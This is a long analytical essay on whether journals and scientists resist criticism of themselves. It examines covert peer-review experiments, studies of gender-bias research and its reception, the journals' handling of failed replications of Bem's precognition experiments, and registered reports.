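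*Science* had also turned down Mahoney's experiment. According to his account, which *Can you trust the published literature?* quotes at length, all three referees were favourable. One thought the paper "certainly publishable in its present form", and the others wanted minor revisions. The editor, Philip Abelson, rejected it anyway. Mahoney made the changes and wrote back to say he was puzzled. Abelson replied that the paper suited a specialised journal, but that *Science* might publish a shorter version as a research report if Mahoney qualified his claims about which areas of research his conclusions covered. Mahoney shortened it and stressed its limitations. Several months later an assistant editor rejected this version too, and advised him to lengthen it and send it to a psychology journal.

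The contradictory advice about length must have been frustrating, and the favourable reports make it less likely that the paper was too weak. But this is Mahoney's account, and the editors' side is missing. Abelson's point about scope was also fair, since *Science* publishes for readers in every discipline and its editors often reject good specialised papers. The refusals could reflect hostility to criticism of peer review, or an ordinary editorial judgment that 67 reviews from a single school of psychology were too narrow a basis for a paper in *Science*.

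Armstrong had proposed, half in jest, an "author's formula" for getting published, which included avoiding important problems, surprising results and challenges to existing beliefs. The two rejections Peters and Ceci received seemed to him to confirm it, and he listed other good studies of peer review that had ended up in less prestigious journals. But one can't tell whether this is a pattern or the usual experience of authors without knowing how often journals rejected equally good papers on other subjects. The 22 professors in Armstrong's survey thought that avoiding challenges to existing beliefs made almost no difference to an author's chances (–0.2 on a scale from –2 to +2), but they predicted the experiment's results badly, so they may have been wrong about this too.

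By the end of the decade, some editors were asking for this kind of research. In 1989, the American Medical Association sponsored a congress on peer review. Two-thirds of the nearly 300 participants were journal editors. According to Serebnick, about 70% of the 35 papers reported investigations, and the association's journal, *JAMA*, decided to publish 60% of the papers. *JAMA*'s editors had helped to organise the congress and could choose what to print, but they did publish evidence that journals were failing at part of their job. One paper found that many journals had no policy for handling retraction requests.

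*Science* itself later ran a covert test of open-access journals. Physics Today's *Science magazine sting investigation finds widespread abuse in open access publishing* describes the test. So by then, the editors of *Science* were willing to publish evidence obtained by deception. But the test embarrassed other publishers' journals, so it gives little evidence of how *Science* would treat a similar test of itself.

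### The complaint against Epstein

The strongest reaction to any of these tests was against Epstein. According to NCCPR, a group of journal editors complained to the National Association of Social Workers, which could have expelled him. They accused him of deceiving editors and using them as research subjects without their informed consent. The association's code of ethics forbade deceit and required researchers to obtain voluntary and informed consent.

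In December 1988 the board that heard the case found that Epstein had broken both rules. He appealed, and the executive committee of the association's directors cleared him, calling the case a "disagreement about proper research methodology". According to NCCPR, the association also threatened a second charge because he had talked to the press about the first. Epstein later tested social work journals again, and *Research on Social Work Practice* published the results in 2004.

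When the *New York Times* asked Mahoney about the case, he said that three editors had tried to have him fired or denied tenure after his own experiment. They failed, and Mahoney is again the only source for the claim. If it is true, some editors went much further than rejecting a paper, since a researcher who loses a job may have to stop doing the research, while a rejected author can try another journal.

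The editors still had a serious case. John Schuerman, who edited *Social Service Review* and led the complaint according to NCCPR, agreed that social scientists may sometimes do without informed consent. He argued that they must weigh the benefits against the harm, which here included taking up the time of many busy reviewers and staff and embarrassing the editors who had accepted the paper. An editor at his own journal had noticed that part of the manuscript came from an earlier article, so he was not protecting his own reputation.

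If each of the 146 journals had asked two referees to spend three hours on the manuscript, the referees would have spent 876 hours, or about 22 working weeks, on a study that never took place. Other authors would have waited longer for their reviews. Covert tests can also make editors more suspicious of honest authors, since a journal normally has to trust that the research in a manuscript happened.

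Embarrassment is a weaker objection, because any study that finds fault with editors will embarrass some of them, and a rule against embarrassing them would forbid the criticism along with the deception. Epstein's defenders argued that informed consent exists to protect people more vulnerable than editors, and that asking for it would have changed the behaviour he wanted to observe. Some commentators thought the complaint had more to do with editors' outrage at being fooled than with ethics. They may be right about the editors' motives, but that does not answer the objection about reviewers' time.

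Giving reviewers a general warning can avoid much of the deception. Reviewers in the later antibiotic experiment received one and still treated the two versions differently, but that experiment had the journals' cooperation. Epstein was testing editors as well as reviewers, so he would have needed consent from the people whose decisions he wanted to study, and those who agreed might have been the most careful ones.

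Deceiving hundreds of people is also easier to defend if the experiment is designed well enough to answer its question. Peters and Ceci took up much less reviewing time than Epstein, but without a comparison group they could not answer their main question about the effect of names. A larger test with proper controls would have taken more reviewing time but might still have been easier to justify.

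### Does research on publication bias suffer from it?

A few famous papers cannot show whether journals generally suppress research that criticises them. Dubben and Beck-Bornholdt took a more systematic approach in the *BMJ* in 2005, checking whether published studies of publication bias showed signs of the same bias. They found no evidence of it.

They used a funnel plot, a graph in which each point shows one study's result and precision. Large studies are precise and cluster near the true value, while small studies scatter widely on both sides, so the plot is shaped like a funnel. If small studies with unwelcome results go unpublished, one side of the wide end will be thin. A great advantage of this method is that it doesn't require access to rejected manuscripts.

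Its weakness is low statistical power, which means it often fails to detect a bias that exists. If small studies would normally fall equally often on either side of the centre, but half of those on one side are never published, two-thirds of the published ones will be on the other side. With 24 small studies, a simple count needs at least 18 on one side to be significant at the 5% level, and a bias this large would produce that only about 26% of the time. The formal tests for funnel plots use more information than a count, but they also often miss bias when there are few studies, so finding no evidence of bias is only weak evidence that there is none.

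A symmetrical funnel would also be hard to interpret, even with a larger sample. A study that finds strong publication bias has a positive result, which journals tend to favour, but it also criticises journals, which editors may dislike. These two preferences could cancel out, making the funnel look symmetrical even if editors treated criticism of their own practices more harshly than other positive findings.

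## How scientists judge research on gender bias in science

Research on gender bias in science criticises a much larger group than journal editors. When it finds bias in hiring, it implicates professors, who also referee papers. The best-known study of this kind is *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues, 2012). In it, 127 professors of biology, chemistry and physics rated a student's application for a job as laboratory manager. The applications were identical except that half the professors saw a man's name and half a woman's. On average, the professors rated the man as more competent and offered him $30,238, compared with $26,508 for the woman. Female professors favoured the man as much as male professors did.

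This critical paper appeared in *PNAS*, one of the most prominent scientific journals, and had about 4,500 citations by mid-2025, according to *REVERSAL* (2025), a blog post by the psychologist Lee Jussim, who has since tried to replicate the study. But some readers dismissed it. Miller (2015), in *Men and women biased about studies of STEM gender bias*, quotes an online commenter who called it "JUNK science". (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.) Moss-Racusin then joined three other psychologists to test whether men judge evidence of gender bias more harshly than women do. She was therefore studying the reception of her own work, and had a stake in how people explained the scepticism.

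### Ratings of an abstract by men and women

*The Quality of Evidence Revealing Subtle Gender Biases in Science* (Handley, Brown and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments. Participants read the abstract of a published article and said how far they agreed with its interpretation of the results, how important the findings were, how well written it was and how favourably they judged it overall. Each participant's rating was the average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

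In the first two experiments everyone read the abstract of the hiring study. The third used an abstract reporting bias against women's conference submissions, and half the participants read a version altered to report no bias.

| Raters | What the abstract reported | Men | Women | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 US adults | Bias in hiring | 4.25 | 4.66 | 0.45 |
| 205 university faculty | Bias in hiring | 4.21 | 4.65 | 0.40 |
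| STEM faculty only | Bias in hiring | 4.02 | 4.80 | 0.74 |
| Other faculty only | Bias in hiring | 4.55 | 4.54 | about 0 |
| 152 US adults | Bias at conferences | 3.65 | 3.86 | 0.20 |
| 151 US adults | No bias at conferences | 3.83 | 3.59 | –0.27 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When d is 0.74, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 70% of the time.

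The second experiment matters most here because it tested faculty rather than members of the public, who are not the criticised party. Its participants all worked at Montana State University, and the STEM result comes from 66 men and 38 women. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.3 to 1.15, and a gap had to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The experiment could therefore have detected a true gap of 0.2 only by overestimating it twofold. The finding of no gap among other faculty is just as imprecise, since a sample of 86 people cannot rule out a gap of 0.4 in either direction.

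Handley and colleagues thought men in STEM might feel threatened, because men could lose some of their advantage if a bias against women were removed. They also considered confirmatory bias, citing Mahoney's experiment on behaviourist referees as the classic example. Reluctance to accept criticism of one's own behaviour can't be the whole explanation, because the hiring study faulted female professors as much as male ones, yet women in STEM rated it higher than any other group did. Men may have had more to lose from the remedy, or women may have found the result more believable.

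The third experiment makes it less likely that men are simply stricter raters, because men preferred the version of the abstract that reported no bias and women preferred the version that reported bias. (Miller's article reverses these preferences.) But the evidence is weak, because the difference between men's and women's preferences was barely significant (p = 0.046) and none of the separate comparisons was significant. Handley and colleagues also ran this control only with the public. Men in STEM may be stricter than women in STEM about any psychology abstract, and the faculty experiment had no second abstract to test this.

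### Which group is biased

The experiments support the claim that men and women judged the same abstract differently, which is weaker than the claim in Miller's headline that they are biased in opposite directions. Women in STEM rated the hiring abstract 4.8 and men rated it 4.0, but the data do not show what rating it deserved. The men were too harsh if it deserved a 4.8, and the women were too generous if it deserved a 4.0. Handley and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which gender is more biased.

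The researchers tried to use faculty outside STEM as a reference point. Men in STEM rated the abstract 0.53 points lower than other men did, a statistically significant difference. Women in STEM rated it 0.26 points higher than other women did, which was not significant. The researchers concluded that the men had been harsh, not that the women had been generous. But individual ratings varied too much for these results to show that men in STEM differed more from the reference group than women in STEM did. The comparison is also valid only if professors of English or history are neutral judges of an experiment on hiring in science.

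*A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence* (Shanks, Coles and Yeo, 2024) treats the gap between men's and women's ratings as the bias, because a rater's gender is no valid reason for a higher or lower rating. Gender alone is indeed no valid reason, but men and women may have different evidence. A woman who has watched a department pass over good female candidates has some reason to believe the hiring study, and a man whose department has worked hard to recruit women has some reason to doubt it. The published evidence was also mixed. Miller pointed out in 2015 that several studies had found a preference for women in real faculty searches.

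The questions made it hard to separate reasonable doubt from unfair marking. In one, participants rated how far they agreed with the interpretation, and prior evidence should affect that rating. No question was about the method alone, so the averaged ratings don't show whether anyone marked down a sound method because of its result, as Mahoney's referees did.

### The larger replication

Shanks and colleagues repeated the public part of the research in three experiments. They recruited 1,171 participants and analysed data from 1,161. Each participant rated the hiring abstract and a second abstract for comparison. In the first experiment, the second abstract was that of the conference study, altered to report no bias. In the other two, it described memory training and had nothing to do with gender.

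Men did not rate the hiring abstract significantly lower than women did in any of the three experiments. Across all three, men gave it an average of 4.46 and women 4.52, a difference of about 1% of the scale. The team calculated that the results were about nine times as likely if there was no gap as if men were harsher. The 95% confidence interval for the effect size, d, runs from about –0.05 to 0.18, which excludes the 0.45 that Handley and colleagues found with a similar sample.

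Inattentive participants could hide a real difference, so the third experiment included comprehension questions. Among the 194 people who passed, men did rate the abstract slightly lower (4.56 against 4.77, p = 0.050 on a one-sided test). But across all the experiments, people who took longer over the survey showed no larger gap, so inattention does not convincingly explain the failed replication.

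The original result may have been partly luck. Shanks and colleagues note that the first two experiments by Handley and colleagues also varied the first author's gender and university. Each extra factor gave the experimenters another chance of a publishable result, although they had good theoretical reasons to look at the rater's gender. Attitudes may also have changed since 2015. The gap seems to shrink in later experiments, but this trend was not significant (p = 0.068).

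Shanks and colleagues concluded that men probably do judge research on gender bias in science more harshly than women do, but that the difference is small. They combined their results with those of Handley's team and of a third group, Xiao, Marie and Strickland. The 11 experiments had more than 3,500 participants and gave an average d of about 0.2, with men harsher in ten of the 11. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen woman would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time.

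Differences between men's and women's ratings may also reflect differences in belief. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, people with a stronger moral commitment to gender equality rated the hiring study more highly, and once the analysis included this commitment, the rater's gender no longer predicted the rating. The parapsychologists and sceptics Koehler studied also favoured research that agreed with their views.

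### Has anyone repeated the faculty experiment?

Shanks and colleagues did not test faculty. They reasoned that if the gap is hard to find in the public, the more complicated pattern among professors is unlikely to replicate. That is a fair reason to be less confident in the faculty pattern, especially since the faculty groups were so small. But Handley and colleagues had predicted a larger gap in STEM because men there have more at stake, and a survey of the public cannot test that prediction.

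No one seems to have published a direct replication of the faculty experiment. Shanks and colleagues mention an attempted replication that casts doubt on the STEM result, and cite a review by Jussim and Honeycutt (2024), in *Bias in Psychology*. But they apparently mean a replication of the 2012 hiring study, in which professors rated a job applicant rather than research about bias.

That replication, *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, by Nathan Honeycutt, Jussim and two colleagues, affects how one should read the ratings. The team ran three experiments with about 1,100 faculty at 55 institutions, using nearly the same materials as the original study. Professors favoured the female applicant, though by less than professors in the original study had favoured the male one.

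In *REVERSAL*, Jussim argues from later experiments that the men who doubted the hiring study were right. They may have been right about its conclusion, and the abstract gave the sample size as only 127. If so, the women's higher ratings look more like the error. But women in STEM could see the same sample size, so it doesn't explain why men and women rated the study differently. A man may also have doubted the result for poor reasons and still been correct. The later experiments provide evidence of how professors treat applicants, but little evidence of how carefully anyone read an abstract in 2015.

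### Reviewers of the replication

The replication was also a critical paper, because a study that fails to find bias against women criticises the researchers who reported the bias rather than the science faculty accused of it. Reviewers could therefore be hostile to a study in this field whether or not it finds bias, depending on who they are.

Jussim's team first sent its plan to *Nature*, which rejected it in 2019. In another post on the same blog, Lee Jussim quotes the reviews at length and interprets them to mean that nobody should replicate the hiring study. One reviewer did write that whether it replicated "is not actually that informative". Another thought a replication would need an interdisciplinary team like the original one, which is a strange requirement because the experiment consisted of a job application and a questionnaire.

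Other comments were more reasonable than Jussim allows. One reviewer agreed that the study should be replicated but found the case for this plan unconvincing. Two worried about relying on a single pair of names, John and Jennifer. Using more names would have tested whether gender, rather than those two names, explained the result, but the study would no longer have been a close replication. *Nature* can also reject a sound plan for not being original enough.

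The reviewers saw a plan without results, so they could not have marked it down for an unwelcome finding. They may have guessed that a replication would threaten a famous paper, but there is no way to tell without *Nature*'s reviews of similar plans on other subjects. The journal *Meta-Psychology* later accepted the plan before the team had collected any data, committing itself to publish the result whatever it was.

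### Counting published papers

Rating an abstract is very different from making a decision about a real paper. Cislak, Formanowicz and Saguy (2018), in *Bias against research on gender bias*, looked for signs of unfair treatment in the published record. They searched two psychology databases for articles from 2008 to 2015 with terms such as "gender bias", "sexism" or "racism" in the title, and kept 355 empirical articles on gender bias and 691 on racial bias. They compared how often the articles in each group reported funding and how prestigious their journals were. They measured prestige by five-year impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive in a year.

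Articles on gender bias appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 2.09, compared with 2.58 for articles on racial bias. After adjustment for the research method and the share of women among the authors, the impact factor was 0.67 points lower for gender bias (standard error 0.20, p = 0.001). The coefficient for funding was –0.20 (standard error 0.09, p = 0.02), which is on the scale of the statistical model, not in percentage points.

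Before adjustment, the difference in funding was smaller and not significant. Of the 355 articles on gender bias, 142 (40%) had funding, compared with 314 of the 691 on racial bias (45%). The difference grew after adjustment because a quarter of the articles on racial bias used qualitative methods, such as interviews, and qualitative articles on either topic were less likely to have funding. Among quantitative articles, 41% of those on gender bias had funding, compared with 51% of those on racial bias.

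Papers on gender bias appear in prestigious journals less often than papers on racial bias, but unfair reviewing is only one possible cause. Cislak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether prestigious journals rejected the papers on gender bias or researchers sent them elsewhere. Suppose researchers write 100 papers on each subject, and prestigious journals accept a fifth of the papers they receive. If researchers send these journals 60 of the papers on racial bias and 40 of those on gender bias, the journals will publish 12 and 8 respectively. They will publish 50% more papers on racial bias even though the editors treated both subjects alike. Differences in funding are also hard to interpret, because the published articles do not show how many researchers applied for a grant.

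About a third of the articles on gender bias appeared in specialised journals such as *Sex Roles*, compared with a sixth of those on racial bias. Cislak and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for this difference, but the adjustment can't distinguish authors who wanted to publish in a specialised journal from those who went there after being rejected elsewhere.

Women's choices of journal could have contributed to the gap, because women made up 66% of authors writing about gender bias and 56% of those writing about racial bias. A February 2026 study, *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals*, found that men and women differ in what they submit to the most prestigious journals. But in the data from Cislak and colleagues, the share of women among a paper's authors did not significantly predict the journal's impact factor,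 so women's choices probably explain little of the gap.

The articles may also have differed in quality. Cislak and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because every article had passed peer review. But journals set different standards, and an article accepted by a less selective journal might have been rejected by a more selective one.

Research on gender bias differs from research on racial bias in other ways. Cislak and colleagues suggest that recruiting a racially diverse sample may cost more, which would give researchers on racial bias more reason to seek grants. Low regard for subjects associated with women could also reduce the prestige and funding of research on gender bias, even if scientists aren't hostile to criticism. James, Buelow and colleagues (2024) found in *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* that men as well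 as women in these disciplines did worse on both measures.

Even if editors and reviewers treated research on gender bias unfairly, the comparison would not show that they were punishing criticism of science. The search covered bias anywhere in society, so an article on sexism in advertising would be included. Research on racial bias can also be just as critical of scientists.

The rating gap also does not explain the publishing gap very well. Cislak and colleagues cite the experiments by Handley and colleagues as support, but they suggest that reviewers probably resemble authors, who in this field are mostly women. If women rate such research more highly, a mostly female group of reviewers should favour it.

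### What the evidence supports now

The claim that scientists resist evidence of gender bias in their own fields therefore rests mainly on ratings by 104 professors at one university. The failed replication with the public does not refute that result, but it makes a gap as large as the professors' 0.74 hard to believe. The gap averaged 0.37 across the three original experiments, including the one with faculty, about 0.2 in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, and less than 0.1 in those by Shanks and colleagues. The 0.74 came from far fewer people than any of these averages.

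A decisive repeat would not be especially difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.74, researchers would need about 30 men and 30 women in STEM. They would need about 100 of each for a gap of 0.4 and about 400 of each for a gap of 0.2. Even the largest of these samples, about 800 people, would be smaller than the 1,100 faculty who took part in the hiring replication. To learn whether professors mark down the method when they dislike the result, researchers would also have to ask about the method separately and give some professors a version that reports no bias, which would require more participants.

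Even a clear result would apply only to opinions of an abstract, given at the end of an online survey. A referee reads the whole paper and has to give an editor reasons, which might reduce the influence of the referee's beliefs or just lead the referee to find better arguments for them. There is reasonable evidence that men in general are slightly more sceptical of this research than women, but almost none about whether journals reject it unfairly.

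## Failed replications in social psychology and the change in the field's norms

*Meta-Psychology* accepted the plan for the hiring replication before the team had any data. Psychology journals did not offer this kind of advance acceptance in 2011. That year, three British psychologists repeated a famous experiment, found no effect, and could not get a leading journal to send their paper to reviewers.

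The experiment was the last of nine by Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* (*JPSP*) published in 2011. Eight of the nine, including this one, seemed to show that people can sense future events. Students looked at 48 words and then typed as many as they could remember. Afterwards a computer picked half of the words at random, and the students practised those. They had remembered more of the words that they were about to practise than of the others.

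### Three attempts to repeat the ninth experiment

Bem asked other researchers to repeat his work and gave them his software. In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) repeated his ninth experiment because it had the largest effect (d = 0.42) and because Bem had said it should be among the easiest to replicate. Each of the three ran it at his own university with 50 people, the same number as Bem, and they registered their plans beforehand. They also fixed a flaw in Bem's study, in which the person who corrected participants' spelling mistakes could see which words the computer had chosen for practice. They gave this job to raters who could not see the words.

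None of the three experiments found an effect. Across all three, the 150 participants remembered slightly fewer of the words they would later practise than of the words they would not (one-sided p = 0.83).

Bem replied that people overestimate how often a real effect will replicate. That is a fair point about any one of the three replications, since a group of 50 would miss an effect half the size he reported more than half the time. But the pooled estimate from all three is about –0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly –0.24 to 0.08, which rules out even half of Bem's effect. The paper was therefore reasonably strong evidence against the experiment it tried to replicate, though not against Bem's other eight.

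The paper also criticized people other than Bem. According to Pocket's *Daryl Bem Proved ESP Is Real*, first published by *Slate* in 2017, one of *JPSP*'s reviewers was the psychologist Lee Ross, a close friend whom Bem had recommended. Ross did not believe in extrasensory perception (ESP) or trust the data, but thought that "by the normal rules" the journal should accept the paper. If Bem had reached a false result by following the normal rules, other psychologists who followed them might have done so too.

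### From one journal to the next

Ritchie, Wiseman and French sent their paper to *JPSP* first. The editor, Eliot Smith, rejected it within days and without review because the journal did not publish replications. In *Replication, replication, replication* (2012), they recall that he was friendly and offered to consider a study that repeated the experiment and added something new. They replied that it made sense to check whether the effect existed before extending it, but he declined again.

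Smith applied the rule to successful replications as well as failed ones. According to The Mary Sue's *Controversy as Journal Refuses to Publish Studies That Fail to Support Precognition*, which relays a report in *New Scientist*, he also rejected a replication that supported Bem, and said "We don't want to be the Journal of Bem Replication". He told *The Psychologist* that the policy was neither new nor unique to his journal, according to Washington Monthly. This is good evidence against confirmatory bias, since an editor who wanted to protect Bem's result would have had reason to publish the successful replication.

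But a ban on replications can still do more harm to criticism, even if it applies equally to successful and failed ones. Rejecting a successful replication leaves readers believing something true with a little less support than they might have had, while rejecting a failed one may leave them believing something false. A failed replication of a *JPSP* paper is always a critical paper, so the ban keeps a whole class of criticism out of the journal, whatever the editor's motives.

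Two other journals also rejected the paper quickly. French later wrote in an article for the Merseyside Skeptics Society that they were high-impact science journals and had not sent it to reviewers either. The *British Journal of Psychology*, which had no rule against replications, did send it out for review. Crooked Timber's *Annals of Interesting Peer Review Decisions* quotes Ritchie as saying that the reviews took many months and that the journal apologised for the delay.

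One reviewer urged the editor to publish the paper. The other found nothing wrong with the procedure but argued that sceptical experimenters might have influenced the participants. The editor agreed with the second reviewer and asked for a fourth experiment, run by someone who believed in psychic powers. The team withdrew the paper.

### Bem as a reviewer

The second reviewer was Bem. French reported in a March 2012 *Guardian* article, *Precognition study and the curse of the failed replications*, that the team had suspected this and that Bem had confirmed it. Bem made the same argument under his own name in *The Psychologist* two months later.

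The editor had good reason to consult Bem, since nobody knew the experiment better. Experimenters' expectations can also affect results, as the psychologist Robert Rosenthal showed in the 1960s. Bem cited three experiments in which Wiseman and a believer, Marilyn Schlitz, had used identical procedures. Schlitz found a significant effect in two of them and Wiseman in none.

The argument was a weak reason to hold up this paper, though. Bem had designed his experiment so that a computer ran nearly all of it, to keep the experimenter's influence small. Assistants or a student, not the sceptics themselves, had run two of the three replications. Ritchie and colleagues point out that neither Schlitz nor Wiseman found an effect in the largest and most tightly controlled of their joint experiments, which the *British Journal of Psychology* had itself published in 2006.

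The objection was also one-sided. If an experimenter's beliefs can affect the results, Bem's own data are just as open to doubt, because he already believed in ESP when he began. He seems to have seen the problem at the time. Pocket describes him telling prospective lab assistants that it would be better if they did not believe in ESP, so that he could say they didn't. A reviewer who asks only the critics to repeat their work with a different sort of experimenter applies a stricter standard to an unwelcome result, much as Mahoney's referees did.

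Years later, Bem, Schlitz and a third researcher tested the idea by replicating another of Bem's experiments at several laboratories. Their planned analysis found no sign of ESP and no link between the results and the experimenters' beliefs. But after adding new statistical tests, they reported that the evidence was highly significant.

The British team sent its paper to a fifth journal, *PLOS ONE*, which publishes online and judges studies on technical soundness, not novelty or importance. The journal received the paper on 16 December 2011, accepted it on 13 February 2012 and published it on 14 March. A reviewer there also raised the problem that participants might have heard of Bem's study in the news. The team answered in a paragraph explaining that the computer chose the practice words at random after the memory test, so knowing the procedure could not have helped anyone.

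### The failed replication that Bem's journal printed

In August 2012, five months after *PLOS ONE* did so, *JPSP* published a failed replication of the same effect. In *Correcting the Past*, Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) reported seven experiments with 3,289 participants and combined the results with those of every other attempt they could find to repeat Bem's two experiments on word recall. The average effect size was 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero.

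This paper was a larger piece of work than the British one, and its meta-analysis arguably made it the "replication and extension" that Smith had asked for. But the difference in size is smaller than it looks, because three-quarters of the participants (2,469) came from a single unpaid online experiment open to anyone. The other six experiments had 820 participants in total, still more than five times as many as the British team had. Bem objected that online samples are unsuitable for this kind of research. The researchers had anticipated part of this objection and had some online participants practise the words before the test, to check that people at home were attentive enough to benefit from practice.

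*JPSP* may have accepted the second paper because it was better, or because a year of bad publicity had made a blanket refusal hard to defend. Zimmer (2012), in *Why Debunking ESP Can Be Interesting*, contrasted this with the struggle of earlier replicators to get into prominent journals. Either way, the journal was willing to print strong criticism of an article it had published, though it had refused criticism in the form of a plain replication.

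Another paper supports the same conclusion. Leif Nelson, one of Galak's co-authors, submitted it with Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn in March 2011. They showed by simulation that combining a few common research habits, such as adding participants until a result appears and choosing among several outcomes afterwards, can raise the rate of false positives from 5% to more than 60%. As a demonstration, they used such habits to "prove" that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger.

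"False-Positive Psychology" faulted the everyday methods of nearly every experimental psychologist. If reviewers punished criticism of the field as such, it should have been much harder to publish than a failed replication of one study on ESP. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who wrote it, thought it "unlikely to be published" and "virtually un-citable". But *Psychological Science*, one of the field's leading journals, published it in 2011, and by 2017 it had nearly 1,000 citations. Unlike a repeat of somebody else's experiment, the paper was new and clever.

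### What journals told authors about replications

*JPSP*'s rule was stricter than most, but few journals encouraged replications. Martin and Clarke read the aims and instructions of 1,151 psychology journals for *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* (2017), and only 33 (3%) stated that they accepted replications.

Most of the other 97% of journals don't mention replications, though people sometimes quote this figure as if those journals refused them. A similar count in neuroscience, *Do Neuroscience Journals Accept Replications?*, found that 28 of 465 journals (6.0%) said they accepted replications, 40 (8.6%) discouraged them indirectly by stressing novelty, and only three said they rejected them. The remaining 394 took no position. A researcher deciding whether to spend a year on a replication might still assume that a journal with no stated position would reject it.

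Editors were more favourable to replications when asked about them. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, a 2020 survey, found that 86% of the 183 editors who took a clear position supported direct replications (studies that follow the original method as closely as possible) or allowed authors to submit them. Many wanted the replication to add something new, which was roughly Smith's condition. Some preferred replications that contradicted the original study, which would bias them in favour of critical papers, at least of this type, and against replications that confirmed what people already thought.

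The survey recorded opinions, not decisions, and editors who dislike replications may have been less willing to say so in 2020 than in 2011. A selective journal that allows replications to be submitted may also reject them before they reach reviewers. *Replication initiatives will not salvage the trustworthiness of psychology*, a 2016 critique, reports that an outgoing editor of *Psychological Science* said he had rejected more than 6,000 submissions in five years without sending them to reviewers. Its author doubted that the top journals would soon give replications the same priority as original research.

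### The dispute over tone

Because journals were slow to publish criticism or unwilling to, critics used blogs and social media, where they didn't need an editor's approval. In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a Princeton psychologist and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, circulated online. It accused some of these critics of "methodological terrorism". The version printed in the association's magazine that November, *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming*, made the same argument without that phrase.

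Fiske objected that online critics bypassed the editors and reviewers who would otherwise check their claims and restrain their language, and that some attacked researchers' integrity and careers as well as their results. She thought this was driving people out of the field, including students and junior researchers who had done nothing wrong. She did not object to criticism itself, but wanted critics to publish it in peer-reviewed journals or send it to the researcher privately.

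The statistician Andrew Gelman answered within days in a long blog post. He argued that the journals had been bad at correcting errors, and that psychologists who welcomed coverage of their findings in newspapers and on television had little reason to complain when the criticism was public too. Other critics replied that when some psychologists complained about a bad tone, they were often just objecting to being told that a result was wrong.

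The British team's experience supports Gelman on the first point. They spent most of a year using the channels Fiske recommended, and received a review from the man they were criticising and several refusals. Private letters would not have helped much either, because readers of the original article would never have seen them.

Fiske's claim about people leaving is harder to assess. She named no one, saying that names would add to the personal attacks, so readers could not check her examples or judge how common they were. The claim could still be true. A junior researcher without a permanent job has much more to lose from a week of online ridicule than a professor does, and people who leave quietly don't appear in any data. But careers also suffer for reasons other than blogs, such as when a student spends years trying to build on a published effect that doesn't exist.

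Critics who want to change minds also have a practical reason to be polite. In experiments on how people react to failed replications, *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) found that belief in the original finding dropped sharply when the original researchers conceded that the new data had overturned it. Researchers are presumably less likely to concede if they feel humiliated. But this gives journals no reason to reject a sound paper for its tone.

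### Acceptance before the results

In response to the British team's article in *The Psychologist*, the psychologist Daniel Simons proposed a journal of replications that would review each study before anyone ran it. The original researchers, or someone they chose, would approve the method, and the journal would then publish the result whatever it was. Simons expected this to make the original researchers more helpful, because they would want a competent test of an effect they believed in.

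From 2013 *Cortex* and then other journals adopted a general form of the idea, the registered report. (A parapsychology journal had tried a forerunner in the 1970s.) It works as follows:

1. The authors submit an introduction, hypotheses, method and analysis plan before they collect the data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the method can answer it, and can ask for changes while changes are still possible.
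3. If the editor is satisfied, the journal commits itself to publishing the paper whatever the results are, provided the authors follow the plan.
4. The authors register the plan, run the study and write it up, and label any analysis they did not plan as exploratory.
5. Reviewers look at the paper again, to check that the authors kept to the plan and that the conclusions follow from the data. They cannot recommend rejection because they dislike the result.

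Reviewing methods before the results are known would have prevented what happened in Mahoney's experiment, because a reviewer who has already approved a method can't easily call it defective after seeing the results. Bem could still have asked for experimenters who believed in ESP, but only before he knew that the sceptics had found nothing.

It does not stop reviewers from blocking a study whose likely result they can guess. If three well-known sceptics plan to repeat an ESP experiment, reviewers can easily tell what result they expect. A hostile reviewer can then call the question uninteresting, as one of *Nature*'s reviewers did with the hiring replication. An editor can still reject the plan for lack of novelty.

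*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% can't be an accurate record of what psychologists find. Even if every hypothesis they tested were true, their studies would need a 96% chance of detecting a true effect to reach that figure, far more than most psychology experiments have. The 44% is much more believable. We would expect it if a little under half of the hypotheses were true and the studies had a 90% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive.

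Not all of the gap is due to the format. More than half of the registered reports were replications, often of results that somebody already doubted, while very few of the ordinary articles were. But even when the research was original, only half of the registered reports supported the hypothesis. Researchers may also choose the format for their riskier ideas, since it guarantees publication even if the idea fails. The comparison does not separate out papers that criticise somebody.

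Bem's first experiment has since been tested in the way Simons wanted. In the original experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, before the computer had decided, and were right 53% of the time. French (2023), in *The Transparent Psi Project*, describes a replication at ten laboratories with 2,115 participants. A panel of 29 experts agreed on the method beforehand. Fifteen of them, including Bem, were sympathetic to his interpretation, and French was one of the sceptics. In the replication, participants were right 49.89% of the time.

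An even larger project followed in November 2025, with 26,483 participants. One of its studies found slightly fewer correct guesses than expected by chance (49.65%, p = 0.013), and a bigger one found no effect (50.07%). *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* reports both and leaves the odd result unexplained. Researchers can now publish repeated tests of a single experiment, including those with awkward results, which would have been difficult under *JPSP*'s old rule. However, two papers on a notorious subject do not show how an ordinary replication fares.

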